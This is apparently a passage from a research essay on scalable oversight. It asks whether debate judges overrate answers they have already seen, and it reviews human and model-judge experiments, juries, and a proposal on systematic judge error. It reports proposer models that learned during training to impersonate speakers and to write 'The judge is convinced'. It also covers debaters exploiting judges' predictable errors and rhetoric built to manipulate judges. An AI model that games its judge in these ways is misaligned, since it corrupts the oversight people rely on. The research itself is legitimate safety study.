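- **Deferring:** the judge treats the AI's choice as evidence that the answer is right. This is reasonable if the judge doesn't overrate the AI.
- **Anchoring:** the answer pulls the judge's estimate towards it because it came first or is easy to think of, even if the judge has no reason to trust it.
- **Overrating the evidence:** the documents themselves seem to support the answer more strongly. This is the effect that resembles hindsight bias.

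People can defer strongly to an AI even when they have no evidence to overrate. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In one of five experiments, people without AI were right 28% of the time and had an average confidence of about 30 out of 100. People who could ask the AI were right 10% of the time, but their average confidence was about 76.

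Participants could also decline to answer. In another experiment, they declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% with it. The effect was about as large when the AI's answer appeared automatically as when people had to ask for it. In one experiment with automatic advice, letting people gain or lose 10 cents per answer raised accuracy only from 7% to 14% among those who saw the advice.

The participants had no documents or arguments to misread, so the main cause must have been trust in the AI. That trust was understandable, because they didn't know the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues show that a proposed answer can make verdicts much less accurate, but for reasons that have little to do with hindsight bias.

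To isolate the effect on evidence, researchers could give everyone the same question and the same documents, with no arguments, and divide them into four groups:

| Group | What they see besides the documents |
|---|---|
| No answer | Nothing |
| Coin toss | One of the two answers, which they know a coin toss selected |
| AI | The same answer, which they know comes from an AI that is right 75% of the time |
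| Known answer | The same answer, which the researchers say is correct |

Participants would state how likely the answer is to be right. They would also guess what share of the no-answer group preferred that answer, and earn money for accuracy. The second question measures how strong the documents seem, and researchers can check the guesses against the no-answer group's actual answers.

A coin toss carries no information, so the coin-toss group should give the same probabilities as the group that saw no answer. If its probabilities are higher, just considering an answer raises confidence, through anchoring or in the way Koehler describes. If its guesses about other people are too high as well, the documents probably seem stronger too. If the AI group gives higher probabilities than the coin-toss group but makes the same guesses about what others prefer, its members are only deferring to the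 AI. If its guesses are also higher, and less accurate, believing that an answer is probably right has made the documents look stronger than they are. Comparing the AI group with the known-answer group would show how much weaker this effect is when people have doubts.

The experiment would need both right and wrong answers, to measure how often inflated support leads people to endorse a wrong one. Another group could write down a judgment of the documents before seeing the AI's answer, but only the comparison with the coin toss would show whether doing so protects people from inflated support or just makes them stubborn.

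Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this with human judges. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, come closest. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a certain theme. Some worked alone, while others saw a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without an explanation. Another group got help exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

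Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they need before they say yes. They measured the second with:

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of real themes that a person accepts, *F* is the share of false themes they accept, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations. When *c* is 0, the person has no bias toward yes or no. A higher *c* means the person needs more evidence to say yes.

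Recommendations lowered the threshold *c* by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Help without a recommendation did not change it significantly. Neither accuracy nor the ability to tell real themes from false ones differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds shifted just as much.

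We would expect the larger drop with explanations if a proposed answer has the most effect when a reason comes with it. But Benk and Miller didn't ask how strong the evidence seemed, and their result has another possible explanation. In their model, people without AI had a *c* of about 1.16, so they were strongly inclined to say no. If the AI said yes more often than they did, anyone who sometimes followed it would say yes more often too. Since *c* moved closer to 0 with the AI's recommendations, the recommendations may have reduced an existing bias rather than created one.

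The experiment would be easier to run on language models, because researchers can give the same model the documents with and without an answer. Jhang did something similar with everyday situations, but told the models that the outcome had happened. Researchers could directly test the second premise on the kind of judge that AI debates often use by instead telling the models that "another model proposes this answer" and, in a separate run, that "a coin toss selected this answer".

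## Whether an opposing debater can undo the effect

An opponent who wants the judge to reject a proposed answer can do three things. It can warn the judge about the bias by saying that the answer looks well supported only because the judge has already read it. It can give reasons for a different answer. Or it can offer a fact the judge can check, such as an input that makes a proposed program fail. The psychology predicts a different result for each.

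### Warnings, reasons and facts

A warning about the bias is probably the least effective response an opposing debater can make. Knowing about the bias didn't help Fischhoff's participants, and an opponent trained to win will warn against right answers as well as wrong ones. As with defence lawyers' closing arguments, if the judge endorses fewer wrong answers after a warning, that might only be because the judge has become more suspicious of every answer.

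Reasons for another answer should help more, since considering the opposite reduces hindsight bias in some experiments. The opponent also supplies these reasons, so the judge avoids the difficulty that seemed to make the exercise backfire when students had to list ten alternatives. But students in Ash's study read arguments for the losing side and became no less biased. A capable debater can also think of a few plausible objections to almost any answer, so a judge who hears some learns little about whether the answer is wrong.

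A judge who is given a fact doesn't have to ignore anything or rebuild an earlier opinion. Suppose again that an AI is right 75% of the time and that a biased judge sees evenly balanced documents as favoring its answer by two to one. The opponent then offers either a reason that counts four to one against the answer or a fact that, once the judge has checked it, counts a hundred to one against the answer.

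| | Unbiased judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the opponent speaks | 75% | 86% |
| After the reason | 43% (rejects) | 60% (accepts) |
| After the fact | 3% (rejects) | 6% (rejects) |

Even if the fact leaves the judge as biased as before, the bias no longer decides the verdict. The fact may also remove the bias, as discrediting the answer did in a study by Hasher and colleagues.

Early debate experiments fit this picture. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debate helped when the debaters could read a science-fiction story and the judges couldn't, so the debaters could offer facts the judges lacked. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found smaller benefits on tasks where the judge could see all the material.

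### One answer or two

In many debates, the judge sees two rival answers. If reading an answer makes the evidence look *k* times more favorable to it, then reading both gives:

apparent support = *L* × (*k*₁ / *k*₂)

*L* is how strongly the evidence really favors the first answer over the second. If both answers get the same boost, the boosts cancel and the judge sees the evidence as it is. They won't cancel completely if one answer comes first or has a better story supporting it. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, two-sided arguments brought people's average trust in the AI close to what it deserved. This is consistent with cancelling, but people may simply have trusted the AI less.

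Proposer-critic debate lacks this advantage. The critic doesn't have to propose another answer, so one answer stays in front of the judge throughout. Elasky and colleagues report that on logic puzzles, mistakes came mostly from inheriting the proposer's framing of the problem, roughly as Koehler's account would predict. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a related weakness in models that train on their own verdicts. The method relies on a model's opinion of an answer it has been shown to track whether the answer is correct, and it didn't.

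### Critics and model judges

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps anyway. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer can check, and compared debate with open consultancy.

They scored the judges with *macro-F1*, because a judge can get a high accuracy just by accepting everything. F1 measures how well a judge picks out one kind of answer:

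F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

For right answers, TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. The same formula gives an F1 for picking out wrong answers, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose that 70 answers out of 100 are right and a judge accepts them all. Its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41, the average of 0.82 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

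The table shows the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem on its own when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
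| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, it cut the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, without much changing how often they rejected right ones. A critic that only made judges stricter would have led them to reject more right answers too, so these judges got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

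This doesn't mean that the critic undid an effect like hindsight bias. Opus 4.5 tended to reject right answers when it saw them without any arguments, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them. The benefit also depends on the judge's instructions. When Elasky and colleagues gave the first Qwen judge a simpler prompt, its performance without a critic improved, and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

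In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also treated its objections as testimony, summarising them instead of checking them. For gpt-oss-20B, having a critic seems to have discouraged checking. Both problems occurred in the same two pairings, so it is hard to know which one mattered. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives a simpler explanation, that the judge has to be above a certain level of capability, but five pairings are too few to settle this either.

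Where debate helped, the judges scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. They may have checked what the critic pointed out, or they may have noticed that the critic was usually right and followed it. The high rates of checking favor the first explanation, but a judge who is following the critic can also write out a derivation that reaches the critic's conclusion. If these judges were following the critic, they were trusting one AI instead of another, which helps only as long as the critic is the more accurate of the two.

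The critic is also susceptible to the effect. It erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers, and it had read the proposer's answer before taking a position. A critic that solved the problem first might be harder to mislead.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first speech. In 94 to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate. This makes sense if the judge mainly needs something to check, because repeating a counterexample doesn't make it stronger.

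Further speeches may matter more for weak judges and during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems, rewarding them when a model judge accepted their answers. It then weakened the judge and let the proposer reply to the critic. With this extra speech, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been without it. The critic easily swayed the weakened judge, so the reply may have helped by defending right answers against bad objections.

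Proposers that trained without a critic learned to impersonate other speakers and to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced". A summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that training with an opponent reduced this kind of cheating. An opponent might do this just by making the judge harder to exploit, without giving it better reasons. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* found some evidence for that in a much simpler setting, where a judge classified images. As the AI became more capable, consultancy made a fixed judge less accurate and debate did not. But debate was barely better than combining the judge's verdicts on random parts of the image, with no debaters. When the researchers trained the judges too, debate did about as well as consultancy.

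### People judging rival answers

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested people as well as models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each of 507 people chose which of two statements about an unfamiliar area of science or technology, such as 3D-printed organs, they thought was true. They then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 acted as debater and consultant, and the researchers told it which statement to defend.

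Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant improvement. In consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started well below chance, so some of its rise may be regression to the mean. The percentages imply that the group had 92 members, and with so few people, 57.6% isn't significantly better than chance.

Two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, a smaller but more reliable improvement. An accuracy of 59% is clearly better than chance, but the difference between these groups and the 80 or so people in consultancy has a margin of error of about 12 points, slightly more than the difference itself.

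People in an earlier study by Rahman and colleagues had much stronger opinions. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptics. They judged claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and could question the AIs. The table shows how often they were right before and after the debates and consultancies.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
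| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. Its advantage over consultancy was significant only for people with mainstream views, mainly because it kept them from being talked out of right answers. They abandoned 13% of their initially correct answers after a debate and 36% after a consultancy. Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates. After consultancies it was 0.335, which is worse than always saying 50%.

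Both studies made the consultant defend the wrong answer about half the time, and then nobody spoke up for the right one. In a debate somebody always does. Rahman and colleagues' figures show how much this matters. People were right 84% of the time after hearing a consultant who defended the right answer, and 37% after hearing one who defended the wrong answer. If an AI picks its own answer and is right with probability *q*, we would expect:

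accuracy after consultancy = 0.84 × *q* + 0.37 × (1 − *q*)

This equals the 70% that people achieved with debate when *q* is about 0.7. With a more reliable AI, consultancy would produce more correct verdicts than debate, assuming its arguments were as persuasive as those in the experiment. But developers who use the verdicts for training care most about wrong answers, and people ended up wrong in 63% of the sessions with a misleading consultant, compared with 30% of the debates.

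Neither study shows that an opponent removes inflated support. The judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment saw both statements and committed themselves before they read any arguments, so neither answer had an early advantage. Debate may have helped them simply by giving them new information.

That would also explain why Carro and colleagues got mixed results with model judges, which already knew many of the facts. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant, and the model did no better with debate than with consultancy.

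Carro and colleagues also told some model judges to start from a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. An opponent can evidently fail to move a judge that leans the other way. But the prompt told the models both to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it if they heard good reasons, so some may just have been following the first instruction.

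### Manipulative rhetoric

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opposing debater protects people from manipulation. In their experiment, 369 people read a debate about a detective story. One AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one AI used a style designed to exploit a bias: it anchored the reader on early information, used fallacious arguments, used jargon or wrote at length. Participants then chose the culprit and earned 50 cents if they were right.

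Using one of these styles made a side 8.6 percentage points more likely to win (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant by itself. The longer speeches also contained an extra reason, so being persuaded by them was partly rational.

Liu and colleagues didn't test hindsight bias. Two features of their experiment also probably made the manipulation look more powerful than it would be in a real debate. They kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models and hadn't moved any the other way. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged from the original debate, so the opponent never responded to the manipulation, whereas a real opponent could have objected. The experiment shows that an opponent's presence alone isn't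 enough to undo the effect.

Some judges noticed the manipulation by themselves. After choosing a culprit, the judges answered questions about bias in the debate, and 88 correctly identified the manipulated side. Of these, 48% had voted for that side, compared with 63% of the other judges. Liu and colleagues manipulated each side equally often, so we would expect about 50% if the rhetoric had no effect on judges who noticed it.

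This is encouraging for debate, because an opponent can point out a trick to judges who would otherwise miss it. A manipulative style is also easier to point out than hindsight bias, because the style is visible in the text, while the inflated support that hindsight bias produces exists only in the judge's mind. But people answered the questions about bias after they had chosen, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided it was wrong. An opponent can also falsely accuse the other side of manipulation, and the experiment didn't test how judges would respond.

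Participants were right 63% of the time when the AI accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. If order caused this gap, its effect was larger than that of the rhetoric, and it would keep the boosts that two rival answers receive from cancelling out. But there were only four stories, and each had a fixed speaking order. The AI accusing the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may have arisen because the second pair was harder.

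Liu and colleagues also asked people to explain their choices. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of those who focused on other things, such as motive. This fits the idea that judges do best when they have something concrete to check, but doesn't prove it, because physical evidence may have been prominent in the easier stories. The researchers suggest testing a checklist that has judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide.

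### When the judge is wrong in a predictable way

Debaters can average out a judge's random mistakes by asking more questions, but this doesn't remove hindsight bias, which shifts judgments in the same direction every time. Theorists call this *systematic error*, and debaters who know about it can steer towards the questions the judge gets wrong.

One proposed defence comes from UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from Britain's AI Security Institute. In the theory of debate, two AIs break a hard question down into smaller ones that a person can answer. The post assumes that the person is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob also gets an unusual power:

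1. Bob chooses a rule *R* that marks some questions as unreliable.
2. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.
3. *R* may mark at most a fraction ε of all questions.

If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors. Suppose her whole case depends on the judge agreeing that an email counts as accepting a contract. Bob can mark questions about emails, reverse the judge's answer and win. To be safe, Alice needs other arguments that depend on different kinds of question, so that Bob can't mark them all. In practice, a frozen copy of Bob could decide which answers to replace, and the researchers would test it on sample questions to check that it didn't mark too many.

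Bob's limit is a fraction of some set of questions, and the post points out that it is unclear which set to use. A person may be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but trained debaters could ask strange ones that nearly all fall within that 1%. A reader also objected that the judgments that matter to any one dispute are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to mark every one of them and defeat even true statements. The same reader asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. The reply was that experts with more time could check some answers, or that developers could raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little.

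Hindsight bias fits poorly with the assumption that errors are rare, because it affects people's judgments on most questions. But it makes an answer wrong only when the question is close, so ε could still be small if the debaters reach questions with clear answers. The debaters could also ask the person each small question without revealing which side the answer would help. Somebody who doesn't know what an email is supposed to prove has less reason to read it in a particular way.

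Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgment as one of five weak points in human supervision of AI and argue that researchers have studied it far too little. In another 2026 paper, Voudouris, Witte and Akata use the term *judge hacking* for debaters learning to exploit a judge's errors. According to Carro and colleagues, that paper shows that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

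### Juries

A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right 70% of the time, like each juror alone. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, a jury of *n* is worth about as much as this number of independent jurors:

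*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured this correlation in juries made up of copies of one model. On one test, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. By the formula, seven Qwen3 jurors are equivalent to about one independent juror, and seven MiniMax jurors to about 1.4. Juries of models from different companies also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

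The Alignment Project, a research fund, has asked for studies of several remedies for systematic human error, such as pooling people's judgments, giving confident people more weight and letting people talk before they decide. Carro and colleagues tried all three. When they combined people's votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards, the best result in their study. Most of that improvement came from the debates, because the individuals whose votes they combined were already right about 61% of the time after reading one. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

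Juries of models gained no significant accuracy from voting, and seven jurors did no better than three. When all the jurors were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, making them reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In discussions without that requirement, jurors in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58.3% to 64.3%, in juries of seven that mixed different models. Carro and colleagues also gave these jurors different personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing the models.

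Hindsight bias is hard for a jury to correct because it pushes nearly every member the same way. A jury might do better if some members assessed the evidence before they saw the answer, since the answer couldn't influence their errors. None of these experiments tried that.
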